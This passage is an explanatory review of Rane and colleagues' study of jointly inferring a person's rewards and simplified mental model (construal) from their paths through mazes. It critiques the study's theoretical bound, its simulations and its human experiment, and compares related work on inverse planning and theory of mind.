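# Sunayana Rane's experiments on jointly inferring human concepts and values

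## Inferring values from behavior, and the simplified picture people plan with

Artificial intelligence researchers often try to infer what people value from what they do. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Ho and colleagues (2024) ask what goes wrong when the observer does not know how a person understands their surroundings. In their example, Alice is walking through a city to get coffee. A bakery sells delicious coffee and her favorite pastry, while a fast food place sells decent but overpriced coffee and has a line. Alice would choose the bakery at any distance, but it is in a closed courtyard that can only be reached through an unlocked building. She does not know about this route, so she buys her coffee at the fast food place. An observer who assumes she knew about it will conclude that she prefers fast food.

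Sunayana Rane, Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton University ran the study with Mark Ho of the Stevens Institute of Technology. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) released it as a preprint in October 2023, and a 2024 version with the same title appeared in the proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society's annual conference. Both versions report the same mazes, the same 100 participants and the same main figures, so the second is not a replication. In the preprint, Alice could cut through the building if only she "knew" that it was unlocked, and the proceedings version changes "knew" to "noticed". The change matters because the theory of planning behind the study is mostly about failing to notice things, which is different from not knowing them.

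### Reading a reward off a path

Rane and colleagues model Alice's errand as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task that takes a series of choices. The model has states (the places where Alice could be standing) and actions (a step in one direction or another). A transition function, T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For example, a step along a street moves Alice one square, but a step into a locked building leaves her where she was. A reward function, R(s, a), assigns a number to each action in each state, and the researchers treat these numbers as a stand-in for what Alice values. The model also includes a starting position and a discount rate γ, a number below 1 that reduces rewards more the further away they are. With γ = 0.9, a coffee worth 10 that is three steps away counts for 10 × 0.9³, or about 7.3.

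A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The best policy always takes the action with the highest sum of reward now and discounted reward later, so that the value of a state is

V(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) },

where the sum runs over all the states s′ that could come next.

People don't always take the best route, so models of them usually allow for some error. A noisy-optimal policy makes better actions more probable without ruling out worse ones. Rane and colleagues get such a policy by adding a bonus for randomness, weighted by β, to the value. The probability of an action is then proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the total reward expected from taking that action and continuing from there. If turning east is worth 5 and turning west is worth 4, a walker turns east 73 percent of the time when β = 1 and 98 percent of the time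 when β = 0.25.

Inverse reinforcement learning runs this machinery backwards. The observer sees a path ζ, a list of states and the actions taken in them, and wants the reward function of the demonstrator, the one who walked it. Bayes' rule gives

P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R) · P(R) / P(ζ).

P(R) is how plausible the observer found each reward function before seeing the path. P(ζ | R) is the probability that a noisy-optimal walker with that reward function would take the path. The observer calculates it by multiplying the policy's probabilities for each action along the path.

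Suppose Alice turns toward the fast food place at three corners where the other turn leads toward the unlocked building, and suppose a walker turns toward the preferred shop nine times in ten. Her path has probability 0.9³ = 0.729 if she prefers fast food and 0.1³ = 0.001 if she prefers the bakery. An observer who began with even odds would end up 99.9 percent sure that she prefers fast food, which is wrong. Watching her make the same choice at more corners would strengthen this mistake.

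The error comes from T, the transition function used in planning to calculate the policy. The calculation usually uses the true transition function. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) write in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* that the standard method assumes the demonstrator has an accurate and complete representation of how the task works. One decent reason for this is that the observer can inspect the streets but not Alice's picture of them. Another is that assuming near-optimal planning supports algorithms that scale up and carry over to new situations. In the preprint's example, an observer who has inferred at home that someone dislikes spinach can predict what that person will order in a restaurant.

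Another reason to hold the transition function T fixed is that letting it vary gives an observer more possible explanations for each path. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that inferring rewards from behavior is ill-posed even when T is known, because many reward functions yield the same behavior. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change what a perfect planner does.

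Adjusting the reward function does not always make up for a wrong T, as Banerjee and colleagues, a team that includes Ho, showed with a simulated driver. The driver tends to ignore ice, on which the car slips sideways with probability 0.4. They recorded 100 drives and then fitted a standard model that was given the real rewards and could add bonuses for driving on ice. The fitted driver was much noisier than the original and sometimes missed the goal. It also kept mostly to the first of two ice patches, whereas the original had used both about equally. The model had only a couple of bonuses to adjust, so a richer reward function might have come closer.

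Earlier papers had also raised the problem of T. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) warns that a wrong transition model can make the reward estimate wrong, and proposes estimating the reward and the agent's beliefs about the dynamics together. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), another team took the rewards as known on a set of training tasks, inferred what users believed about the dynamics, and used those beliefs to infer what the users wanted in new tasks. Neither version of the study by Rane and colleagues cites either paper. The study's additions to this earlier work are mainly psychological: an account of where a person's mistaken transition function comes from, and a comparison with human observers.

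### Construals, and which details people keep

That account rests on the idea of a construal, the simplified version of a situation that a person plans with. Rane and colleagues describe it as an interpretation of a problem in terms of a set of concepts and what those concepts imply about causes and effects. Someone whose construal of a street leaves out the bike lane may stand in it without expecting bicycles, and a naive observer might think they want to be hit.

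Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) formalize this idea in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, published in *Nature* in 2022. They break a task into separate cause-and-effect relationships, such as "walking into this obstacle stops you". A construal c is a subset of these relationships, and multiplying them together gives a simplified transition function. The states, actions and rewards do not change. A person with a poor construal therefore wants the same things as anyone else with those rewards, and is wrong only about which actions lead to which states.

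Which subset should a person use? Ho and colleagues call their answer value-guided construal, and define the value of representation as

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c).

Here π_c is the best plan for the simplified world, U(π_c) is how well that plan does in the real one, and C(c) is the effort of holding the construal in mind, which they set equal to the number of relationships in it. A plan can look fine in the simplified world and fail in the real one, as when a person planning to drag a coffee table across the room leaves the couch out of the construal and stumbles over it. In the mazes that Ho and colleagues used, each step subtracts 1 from the total and so does each represented obstacle, so an obstacle is worth including only if ignoring it would add more than about one step. A plain-language summary, also titled *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, offers a quick test,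 which is that an obstacle belongs in the construal if removing it would change the best route.

The mazes were 11 by 11 grids with a black cross in the middle, and the twelve mazes in the first set each had seven blue obstacles. Participants moved a circle to a goal with the arrow keys. After each maze, the researchers highlighted the obstacles one at a time and asked how aware of each the participant had been. Because such ratings are indirect, the researchers also ran several variants. In one, the obstacles vanished at the first move, which forced people to plan in advance. In another, participants had to say which of two locations an obstacle had occupied. This variant used four "critical" mazes, in which some obstacles mattered a great deal to the plan but were far from the best path. In the last, each obstacle stayed hidden until the participant hovered over it, so the researchers could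 watch people gather the information they needed. The table shows how much each measure changed when the model's predicted probability of including an obstacle was one standard deviation higher.

| Variant | Participants | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles always visible | 161 | Awareness rating, 0 to 1 | +0.133 |
| Obstacles vanish at first move | 162 | Awareness rating, 0 to 1 | +0.115 |
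| Critical mazes, location question | 78 | Odds of a correct answer | about × 1.9 |
| Critical mazes, location question | 78 | Confidence, 0 to 1 | +0.104 |
| Critical mazes, awareness question | 78 | Awareness rating, 0 to 1 | +0.175 |
| Hidden obstacles, first set of mazes | 167 | Odds of hovering | about × 2.0 |
| Hidden obstacles, critical mazes | 179 | Odds of hovering | about × 2.2 |

People might remember an obstacle simply because they looked at it or walked past it. To test this, Ho and colleagues showed the same patterns to new participants who only had to watch for a red dot, and had others follow a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's path. Neither group needed to plan. The model still predicted what the planners remembered when both groups' memories were taken into account. The effect on correct answers fell only slightly (the coefficient went from 0.648 to 0.58),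 but the effect on awareness ratings in the critical mazes fell by about two thirds, from 0.175 to 0.054. Much of what people report being aware of therefore comes from looking and moving. Similarly, in a comparison with ten rival predictors, value-guided construal was the most or second most useful on every measure, but in the first experiment an obstacle's distance from the path walked predicted awareness better.

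A harder objection is that it's unclear how anyone could find the best construal. Ho and colleagues computed it by planning with every possible subset of obstacles, which for seven obstacles means 128 separate plans, and they said clearly that they weren't describing how people think. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, argue that the search takes more computation than it saves, because judging a simplification exactly requires a simulation with everything in it. In their alternative, a person starts with a nearly empty picture, imagines walking, and adds an obstacle when the next imagined step runs into it. The obstacle may drop out of the picture again later.

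Chen and colleagues reanalyzed the 2022 data with the just-in-time model. It predicted memory for locations about as well as value-guided construal did, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93 respectively. It predicted hovering clearly better, with correlations of 0.88 against 0.65 in the first set of mazes and 0.95 against 0.74 in the critical mazes. The researchers also ran a new experiment to distinguish the two models, in which people predicted where a falling ball would land. Participants tended to remember objects that the ball would hit, even when those objects didn't affect the outcome. Their memory correlated at 0.84 with the just-in-time model's predictions and at −0.65 with those of value-guided construal.

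The evidence is strong that people plan with only part of what is in front of them, but much weaker that they pick the best part. This matters little for Rane and colleagues' work, because an observer of Alice needs to allow for a simplified transition function but does not much need to know how she arrived at it.

### Why a simplification outlasts its use

Taken literally, value-guided construal makes the wrong prediction about Alice. She strongly prefers the bakery, and whether she can reach it depends on one unlocked building. Representing that building takes little effort and helps her a lot, so the best construal of her city would include it. Her mistake needs another explanation, either ignorance or some reason why people keep using a simplified picture that no longer helps them.

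Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023), in *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, supply the second kind. They start from functional fixedness, the tendency to overlook an unfamiliar use of a familiar thing. In the 1940s the psychologist Karl Duncker gave people a candle, matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to mount the lit candle on a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. People kept missing this because they saw the box as a container, though they accepted the answer as soon as they heard it. Ho, Cohen and Griffiths attribute such lapses to people avoiding the effort of representing details, as before, and also the effort of switching from one representation to another.

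Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shortcut saves six steps and takes one unit of effort to represent. Under the 2022 formula, a person should notice it, for a net gain of five. But if changing their picture of the maze takes another eight units, they do better in that maze to keep taking the longer route. The change would be worth the effort over a series of such mazes, but someone who considers only the current maze will keep putting it off.

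Ho described the test in an article for SPSP, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Participants navigated mazes of blocks with notches in them. In the early mazes the notches were of little use, so people could treat each block as solid without losing anything. In later mazes the notches were shortcuts. The researchers compared people's routes and reaction times with those of computer programs that simplified the mazes and kept using the same simplifications. In two preregistered online studies, with 377 and 294 adults, a model with both costs explained the good routes, the bad routes and the reaction times. People ignored the notches in the early mazes, and many kept treating the blocks as solid after the notches became useful.

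In that article, Ho draws a comparison with a building in a city, which a pedestrian can treat as one large obstacle or as a set of rooms and hallways with a way through. Alice's situation is nearly the same, and Rane and colleagues built their test on mazes of the same kind. Their demonstrators, though, are simulated walkers with no past experience of useless notches. The researchers decided in advance whether each one would see a way through or a wall.

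## The joint model and its test on simulated walkers

Rane and colleagues gave the same paths to two observers that differ in one assumption. The reward-only model is the standard method. It applies Bayes' rule to the reward alone, and its posterior, P(R | ζ), uses the likelihood

P(ζ | R) = Π π(a | s; R, T),

where Π multiplies the noisy-optimal policy's probabilities along the path and T is the true transition function. The joint model replaces T with a construed transition function, T̃, and treats it as a second unknown:

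P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃) / P(ζ), with P(ζ | R, T̃) = Π π(a | s; R, T̃).

The likelihood, P(ζ | R, T̃), is high when the path would be a sensible plan for someone who wanted those things and pictured the world that way. Because the prior, P(R, T̃), covers pairs, it can link the two unknowns. For example, someone who loves the bakery has more reason to find out which buildings are unlocked. P(ζ) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. An observer who only wants to know the reward then adds up the probabilities of all the pairs that contain it:

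P(R | ζ) = Σ P(R, T̃ | ζ), where the sum runs over the construals T̃.

The reward-only model is the special case in which the prior gives probability 1 to T̃ = T. Under that prior, no path can count as evidence that the demonstrator overlooked something. The joint model can treat a path as such evidence, but it needs a list of construals to consider. Rane and colleagues wrote a list of two by hand. The model's equations do not include the effort costs that Ho and colleagues used to predict which details people leave out.

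### Twelve paths through three grids

In each maze, a walker starts at a blue circle and heads for a pink goal or a yellow one. Dark blue blocks, each three cells by three, stand in the way. As in *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, the blocks have notches that a walker can pass through, here colored light blue. In Alice's errand, the blocks are buildings, the notches are the unlocked ones, and the pink goal is the bakery. Small grids are normal in this line of work. Banerjee and colleagues explain that earlier studies of construals used simple settings to control the experiments tightly.

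Each simulated walker has one of two reward functions, with the higher value on either pink or yellow. It also has one of two construals, treating either notches as passable or every block as solid throughout. These combine into four scenarios, each with one path on each of three grids, for twelve paths in total. The models evaluate the three paths of a scenario together, so one reward function and one construal must account for all three.

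The researchers variously describe the second kind of walker as not noticing notches, not understanding them, or not realizing that they are passable. These descriptions are indistinguishable in the model because each gives the same T̃, in which a step into a notch leaves the walker where it was.

In the main text, Rane and colleagues describe the pink goal as unreachable without notches. According to a caption in the preprint, however, a walker can reach pink without notches in the leftmost grid. The proceedings version omits this exception, although it still reports that the walker in the hard case reaches pink in one of the three grids.

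### What the two models inferred

When the walker understands notches, the two models do equally well, as expected, since the reward-only model's assumption is correct. When the walker overlooks notches but prefers yellow, the assumption is wrong but does no harm, because the walker still goes to the goal it prefers.

The models reach opposite conclusions in the hard case, where the walker prefers pink and does not notice notches. It goes to pink in the leftmost grid and to yellow in the other two. The joint model correctly infers that pink has the higher reward, while the reward-only model confidently infers that yellow does. Rane and colleagues attribute this error to the larger number of visits to yellow, but it also depends on the reward-only model's assumption that the walker could see a way to pink in all three grids. Under that assumption, each trip to yellow is a choice of yellow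 over pink.

The comparison favors the joint model by design, because the walkers used the same two construals that the joint model considered, and the right explanation was not available to its rival. The result is still informative, because three paths might not have been enough to identify the right explanation even when it was available. The preprint's text does not state the noise level, discount, rewards or priors used for the inferences, though the researchers posted their code. A simplified version with invented numbers shows what the inference depends on.

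### A toy version of the hard case

The following calculation is an illustration, not the one Rane and colleagues ran. It uses only the goal the walker reaches and ignores the individual steps. Suppose that a walker picks its preferred goal with probability 0.95 when both goals seem reachable, and otherwise goes to the only goal that seems reachable. Without notches, pink is reachable only in grid 1, while yellow is always reachable. The walker goes to pink, then yellow, then yellow. The table gives the probability of each choice for each type of walker.

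| Preferred goal | Notices notches? | Grid 1: pink | Grid 2: yellow | Grid 3: yellow | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pink | Yes | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0024 |
| Yellow | Yes | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0451 |
| Pink | No | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Yellow | No | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

The reward-only model uses only the first two rows. With equal priors, it gives yellow a probability of 0.0451 / (0.0451 + 0.0024), or 95 percent. The joint model uses all four rows and gives pink a probability of (0.95 + 0.0024) / 1.0475, or about 91 percent. It also assigns a probability of about 95 percent to the walker not noticing notches.

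After grid 1, both models give pink a probability of 95 percent. The reward-only model's estimate falls to 50 percent after grid 2 and 5 percent after grid 3, while the joint model's falls to 91 percent after grid 2 and stays there. A trip to yellow in these grids is strong evidence against pink only if the walker could see a way to pink, and by then the joint model has a better explanation, which is that the walker could not see one.

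Without grid 1, the observer sees only two trips to yellow. The joint model then gives pink a probability of only about 35 percent, so it favors the wrong goal. More mazes like grids 2 and 3 would not fix this. Even if the observer became certain that the walker ignores notches, the probability of pink would rise only to 50 percent, because such a walker has to go to yellow whichever goal it prefers. In the real mazes, a walker who goes the long way around a notched block also reveals its construal, but that is almost no evidence about whether it would like to be at the pink goal. Recovering the right goal therefore depends on grid 1, where a walker who ignores notches can still choose between the goals.

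The result depends much less on the prior for the construal. With all three grids, pink comes out ahead as long as the observer began with more than about a 4.5 percent chance that the walker would not notice notches. In general, if the walker picks its preferred goal with probability p, the prior odds of not noticing have to exceed p(1 − p). That product is never more than 1/4, so a prior chance above 20 percent is enough even for a very careless walker. The observer therefore doesn't need a good estimate of how often people miss things.

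The extra flexibility has a drawback, though here it is small. If a walker goes to yellow all three times, the reward-only model assigns a probability of more than 99.9 percent to a preference for yellow. The joint model assigns about 97 percent, because the walker might have wanted pink and slipped in grid 1. The joint model can also be wrong where the reward-only model is right. A walker who notices notches and prefers yellow will produce the sequence pink, yellow, yellow about 4.5 percent of the time, and the joint model will then infer that the walker prefers pink. If almost everyone noticed notches, most walkers with that sequence would in fact prefer yellow.

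### The theoretical bound

Before the simulation, Rane and colleagues argue theoretically that ignoring construals can lead to bad results. Their argument rests on a theorem from *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020), which studies a learner that watches an expert whose world works differently from the learner's, such as a self-driving car that learns from demonstrations on a car with different technical characteristics. The learner uses maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which picks the most random policy among those that would visit each state as often as the expert does.

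They compared two such learners. The first sees an expert who acts under the learner's own transition function, T, and the second sees one who acts under a different function, here T̃. Each learner then acts under T, and its return is the discounted total of true rewards that it can expect to collect. Theorem 1 limits the gap between the two returns:

|V₁ − V₂| ≤ γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² · max over s, a of ‖T(· | s, a) − T̃(· | s, a)‖₁.

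R_max is the largest absolute reward. The last factor, the mismatch, is the largest total difference between T and T̃ for any state and action, where the total is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give to each possible next state.

Rane and colleagues treat the first learner as an observer who models construals and the second as one who does not. They call the bound tight and conclude that the risk of ignoring construals "grows rapidly" as the discount rate, the maximum reward or the mismatch increases.

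That conclusion does not follow, because the theorem only puts an upper bound on the loss, and the bound can rise while the loss stays at zero. The bound is also too high to be useful here. Suppose a walker steps toward a notch, and it ends up in the notch with probability 1 under T but stays where it is with probability 1 under T̃. The differences in probability add up to 2, the largest mismatch possible. With γ = 0.9 and a maximum reward of 1, the bound is 0.9 / 0.01 × 2 = 180. But a walker who received the maximum reward at every step forever would total 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and one who lost 1 at every step would total −10. Two policies can therefore differ by at most 20, whatever the observer gets wrong.

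The bound is little more useful at other discount rates. At 0.99, which Viano and colleagues used in their main grid experiments, the bound is 19,800 and the largest possible difference is 200. When moves are deterministic, the mismatch is either 0 or 2, and the bound for an ignored notch is below the largest possible difference only if the discount rate γ is less than 0.5. At 0.5, a goal ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its value, so a walker would have little reason to head for it.

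The same looseness is a known problem with the simulation lemma, a related group of results that limit the error in estimating how well a policy will do when the transition function is slightly wrong. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel (2024) shows that existing versions become vacuous at large discount factors because they handle the compounding of probability errors badly. Lobel's replacement bound grows less than proportionally with the error in the transition function. It applies to predicting a policy's value, not to inferring rewards, so it doesn't directly repair Rane and colleagues' argument.

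The bound also doesn't depend on which notches matter. It uses the largest mismatch anywhere in the maze, so an ignored notch in a far corner produces the same 180 as one that is the only way to the pink goal. Yet according to the theory of construals that Rane and colleagues build on, people mostly leave out details that make little difference to their plans.

### What "tight" means

Mathematicians usually call a bound tight when some example reaches it. To support calling their bound tight, Viano and colleagues give an example with three states. From the starting state, a good action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and a bad action leads to a state that gives −1. In the expert's world, the good action fails with probability ε and leads to the bad state, so the expert ends up there a fraction ε of the time even though it always chooses the good action. The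 good action always works in the learner's world. The learner copies how often the expert visits each state, so it deliberately takes the bad action with probability ε.

The mismatch in this example is 2ε, and the learner loses γ / (1 − γ) times that. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the loss is 1.8 and the bound is 18. Both grow in proportion to the mismatch, but the bound is larger by a factor of 1 / (1 − γ), which is ten here. The bound is therefore "tight" in its dependence on the mismatch, but the example doesn't show that it is tight in its dependence on the discount rate.

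Theorem 1 also assumes an expert who plans perfectly, while Rane and colleagues assume a noisy-optimal one in the mazes. For noisy-optimal experts, Viano and colleagues derive a looser bound with an additional term. At γ = 0.9, with a maximum reward of 1, four possible actions and a mismatch of 2, that term adds more than 4,000 to the 180 from Theorem 1.

Another gap is that the theorem's expert lives in a world that actually works differently, whereas Alice walks through the true city with false beliefs about it. This makes no difference for a perfect planner in these mazes, because a walker who mistakes a notch for a wall never tries to enter it. But a noisy walker might stumble into a notch and come out on the other side. Finally, the theorem's first learner does as well as the best possible policy, so replacing it with the joint model assumes that the joint model has already recovered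 everything it needs to know about the reward.

### Wrong rewards and lost returns

Rane and colleagues read the bound as showing that an observer with the wrong transition function "may drastically mis-estimate the reward function". But the bound is about returns, and an error in the reward function does not always lower the return. An observer who wrongly thinks that Alice prefers fast food will do her no harm on a street where the bakery is closed, but will send her to the wrong shop on a street where both are open. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) makes the general point that some environments turn small errors in the reward into large losses, so no one can limit the damage in advance without knowing where the inferred reward will be used.

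*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) has a result about the reward itself that would suit the argument better. Skalse and Abate measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies the same way. They proved that if the observer's transition function is even slightly wrong, standard methods cannot guarantee an inferred reward within any distance below 0.5 of the true one. At 0.5 the two reward functions are almost unrelated. In their analysis, a wrong guess about how noisy the demonstrator is does not make the inferred reward less accurate.

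An invented example shows how such a small error can matter. Suppose the observer thinks a certain step is equally likely to lead to either of two squares. A reward of 1,000 on one square and −1,000 on the other then averages to zero, so the observer cannot distinguish it from no reward. If the chances are really 51 and 49 percent, the step is worth 20 on average. With larger rewards, an even smaller error would matter just as much.

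This is a worst case, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of candidate rewards may avoid it, provided the true reward stays in the set. The mazes have only two candidate rewards, which excludes huge rewards that cancel out. The theorem therefore supports the general worry about wrong transition functions, but it doesn't explain the failure in the hard case, which came from a large error about one or more notches, not a tiny one.

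Viano and colleagues' experiments are better evidence than their bound that mismatches reduce performance in practice. They used grids in which moves sometimes went astray, and varied how often this happened to the expert and to the learner. The standard learner's performance fell as the mismatch grew. However, these mismatches were all below 0.4, while ignoring a notch produces a mismatch of 2.

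The same paper offers an alternative to working out what the expert believed. The learner trains against an imaginary opponent that sometimes takes control and makes the worst available move, with a recommended probability of half the mismatch. In the three-state example, this removes the loss. For an ignored notch, half the mismatch is 1, so the opponent would always be in control and the learner could not learn anything useful. This hedging suits a world that is slightly more slippery than expected, but when someone has missed a doorway, trying to infer what they saw looks like the better approach.

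The case for the joint model therefore rests on the simulation. Rane and colleagues introduce the simulation to show that the performance gap exists in practice, but they report the probability that each model assigns to each preference. To measure a gap in performance, they would have had to let each observer act on its conclusion, for instance by choosing a goal for the walker, and count the reward lost. If the goals are the only source of reward and each gives between 0 and 1 on arrival, choosing yellow for a walker who prefers pink reduces the reward by at most 1.

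## What 100 participants inferred from the same paths

Rane and colleagues then showed the twelve paths to 100 people, presenting the walkers as people named Janet, Andrea, David and Jack. Participants watched each walker, one per scenario, cross the three grids in turn. A moving black circle showed each step, and green triangles marked the path. After each walker's last grid, participants answered two true-or-false questions about whether the walker realized that notches could be crossed and whether the walker preferred pink to yellow. They could scroll up to review the paths. The researchers scored "true" as 1 and "false" as −1, and put the models' probabilities on the same scale.

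Neither version of the study reports how the researchers recruited participants, whether they excluded anyone, or whether the order of the walkers varied. The preprint's p-values imply exact counts of 99, 70, 98 and 98 correct answers out of 100. The table shows these results next to the answers each model would give if it were completely confident.

| Scenario | Participants correct about the reward | Mean score for "prefers pink" | Joint model, if certain | Reward-only model, if certain |
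|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices notches, prefers pink | 99% | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard case | 70% | 0.40 | 1 | −1 |
| Notices notches, prefers yellow | 98% | −0.96 | −1 | −1 |
| Misses notches, prefers yellow | 98% | −0.96 | −1 | −1 |

Only the hard case is informative, because both models and nearly all participants agree on the other rows. In the hard case, 70 of the 100 participants answered pink, whereas almost everyone would have answered yellow if people simply picked the goal that the walker visited most often. Coin flips would produce 70 or more pink answers only about four times in 100,000. In a larger group of similar people, the share answering pink would probably be between 60 and 78 percent.

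### A correlation over four points

Rane and colleagues report that participants' reward judgments correlate at 0.970 with the joint model's (p = 0.029) and at 0.757 with the reward-only model's (p = 0.242). Each correlation has only four data points, one per scenario. Correlating the human scores in the table with the two columns of certain answers reproduces both values, so the whole difference between the models comes from one reversed answer in the hard case.

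The p-values add little. With four data points, the two-sided p-value of a correlation is 1 minus its size, so only a correlation above 0.95 can be significant at the usual 5 percent level. The number of participants doesn't enter the calculation, so the same percentages from ten thousand people would give the same p-values. One correlation passes the threshold and the other does not, but this doesn't show that the two differ significantly from each other.

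The correlations also poorly measure how people handled the hard case. If participants had split evenly there, as if guessing, the joint model would still have correlated with their answers at 0.90, and the reward-only model at 0.87. The joint model would have had the higher correlation even if only 48 participants had answered pink.

In the proceedings version, Rane and colleagues add a more direct test, comparing how many participants thought each of the two walkers who missed the notches preferred pink. Seventy thought so of the walker who did prefer pink, and 2 thought so of the walker who preferred yellow, a significant difference (χ²(1) = 40.05, p < .0001). The paper does not explain the calculation. An ordinary two-by-two test on these counts gives about 100, but it treats the answers as coming from different people, and each participant judged both walkers. McNemar's test, which is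 meant for paired answers, gives between 64 and 68, depending on how the answers pair up. A Wald test on the odds ratio gives 40.3, so the published figure may come from a logistic regression. The difference is far too large to be chance on any of these calculations.

### What the 70 percent could mean

The joint model was about as confident in the hard case as in the other three, but people did noticeably worse there. They leaned toward the same answers as the model, but less strongly in the hard case. If the model's score in that case had been 0.9 instead of 1, its correlation with the human answers would have been 0.979.

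An average of true-or-false answers doesn't show how sure anyone was. The 70 percent could come from 100 people who all leaned mildly toward pink, or from 70 who were certain of pink and 30 who were certain of yellow. The share of participants who worked out the answer would be 40 percent if the rest guessed, or 70 percent if the rest counted visits and answered yellow. A rating scale would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

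A more serious problem is that participants could have reached the right answers without thinking about notches. Only the two walkers who prefer pink ever go there. Someone who answered "prefers pink" whenever a walker had visited pink would therefore be right in all four scenarios, and this rule's answers would correlate with the human scores at 0.970, the same as the joint model's. If about 70 people followed this rule and 30 counted visits, the results would be similar to those observed.

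Swapping the colors in the hard case would have tested this. A walker who missed notches and preferred yellow would then go to yellow once and to pink twice. Participants who used the one-visit rule or counted visits would answer pink, while those who reasoned about the notches would answer yellow. Changing the order of the grids would also have been useful, since a participant could get every answer right by repeating the walker's choice in the first grid.

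The answers to the question about notches are also relevant, but Rane and colleagues show them only as bars in a figure, without percentages. They also don't report whether the participants who thought the hard-case walker had missed the notches were the ones who answered pink. Joint inference predicts a strong link between the two answers. In the toy version of the hard case described earlier, pink has a probability of 95 percent if the walker missed the notches and 5 percent if the walker saw them. The researchers posted their data, so anyone could check for this link in individual participants' answers.

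At least some participants probably thought about the notches, since one of the two questions was about them. But the published reward judgments alone cannot establish Rane and colleagues' claim that people "use their knowledge of construals".

### What the instructions gave away

Participants read in the instructions, reproduced in the preprint's appendix, that notches can be hard to see and that a walker might not be paying attention to them. They also read that each walker always picks the preferred color if that goal seems accessible, but that some goals, "like the pink goal here", might seem inaccessible to someone ignoring the notches. Participants then practiced on one walker before judging the other four.

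Participants who took these instructions literally could solve the hard case with a short deduction and no probabilities. In the first grid the walker could reach pink without notches and went there, so the walker prefers pink. In the other two grids the walker went to yellow, so pink must have seemed inaccessible, which means that the walker was ignoring the notches. It is therefore surprising that 30 percent got the hard case wrong after reading the rule.

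The instructions make the comparison with the joint model fair, because Rane and colleagues also gave that model its two possible construals in advance. But the paper introduces the experiment by asking how people infer intentions "in practice", and concludes that humans are "highly adept" at reasoning about construals. In everyday life, nobody tells an observer that the person they are watching may have missed an unlocked door. Thinking of that possibility may be the hard part, and the instructions gave it to the participants. The study therefore shows, at most, that most people can reason about construals once they are told that a person may overlook something. A second group that read the instructions without the sentences about attention would have shown how many people do this unprompted.

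An earlier study that Rane and colleagues cite gives some evidence that people bring up ignorance and false beliefs unprompted, at least when a path looks odd and someone asks them to account for it. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) showed people a path through a small map of restaurants and asked them to explain it in their own words. In one version, with 31 participants, the walker skips a nearby donut store and goes to a branch further away. One participant suggested that he "did not know there was a closer location". In the other version, with 40 participants, the walker takes a long route past a closed noodle shop to a vegetarian cafe. Some participants guessed that he had wanted noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the cafe.

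Another experiment in the same paper resembles the hard case. Fifty participants saw a walker choose a donut store twice and the vegetarian cafe once, then judged which the walker preferred. Here the possible explanation for the donuts was temptation rather than a missed route. Evans and colleagues report that 54 percent chose the cafe, close to the 59 percent probability their model gave it. They describe this as a majority, with a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 7 points. But for 50 people, 7 points is one standard error, so the interval should be about twice as wide, and the result is compatible with guessing. It does suggest that people don't just count visits, but the 70 percent in Rane and colleagues' hard case is considerably stronger evidence.

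### The food-truck experiments

Psychologists had been testing joint inference about beliefs and desires for more than a decade before Rane and colleagues' study. Much of this work belongs to Bayesian theory of mind, which holds that people understand others by inferring, in line with Bayes' rule, the beliefs and desires that would make their actions sensible. Neither version of Rane and colleagues' paper cites the best-known test, *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* by Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017).

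In the test, a hungry student leaves an office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, which has only two parking spots for them. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. The student walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck there, and turns back to the Korean one. Participants judged that the student liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot. They could not have reached this answer by counting visits to each truck, because the Mexican truck never appears.

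The model behind the test describes a student who sees whatever is in the line of sight, updates their beliefs, and then plans. For a single action A, the observer calculates

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) · Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) · Pr(P | S) · Pr(B₀, D, S).

S is the actual situation, P is what the student sees of it, and D is what the student wants. B₀ and B₁ are the student's beliefs before and after looking. From right to left, the factors are the observer's prior, the chance of seeing P in situation S, the change in belief that P brings about, and the chance that someone with those beliefs and desires would do A. Rane and colleagues' joint model has counterparts to the first and last factors but not to the middle two, because its walkers never learn anything on the way.

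Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three alternative models. Sixteen people rated how much the student liked each truck and what the student had expected to find in the far spot, in 73 scenarios that varied the buildings, the trucks, the starting point and the path. To guard against overfitting, the researchers repeatedly fitted each model to some of the scenarios and tested it on the rest. The table gives each model's median correlation with people's ratings.

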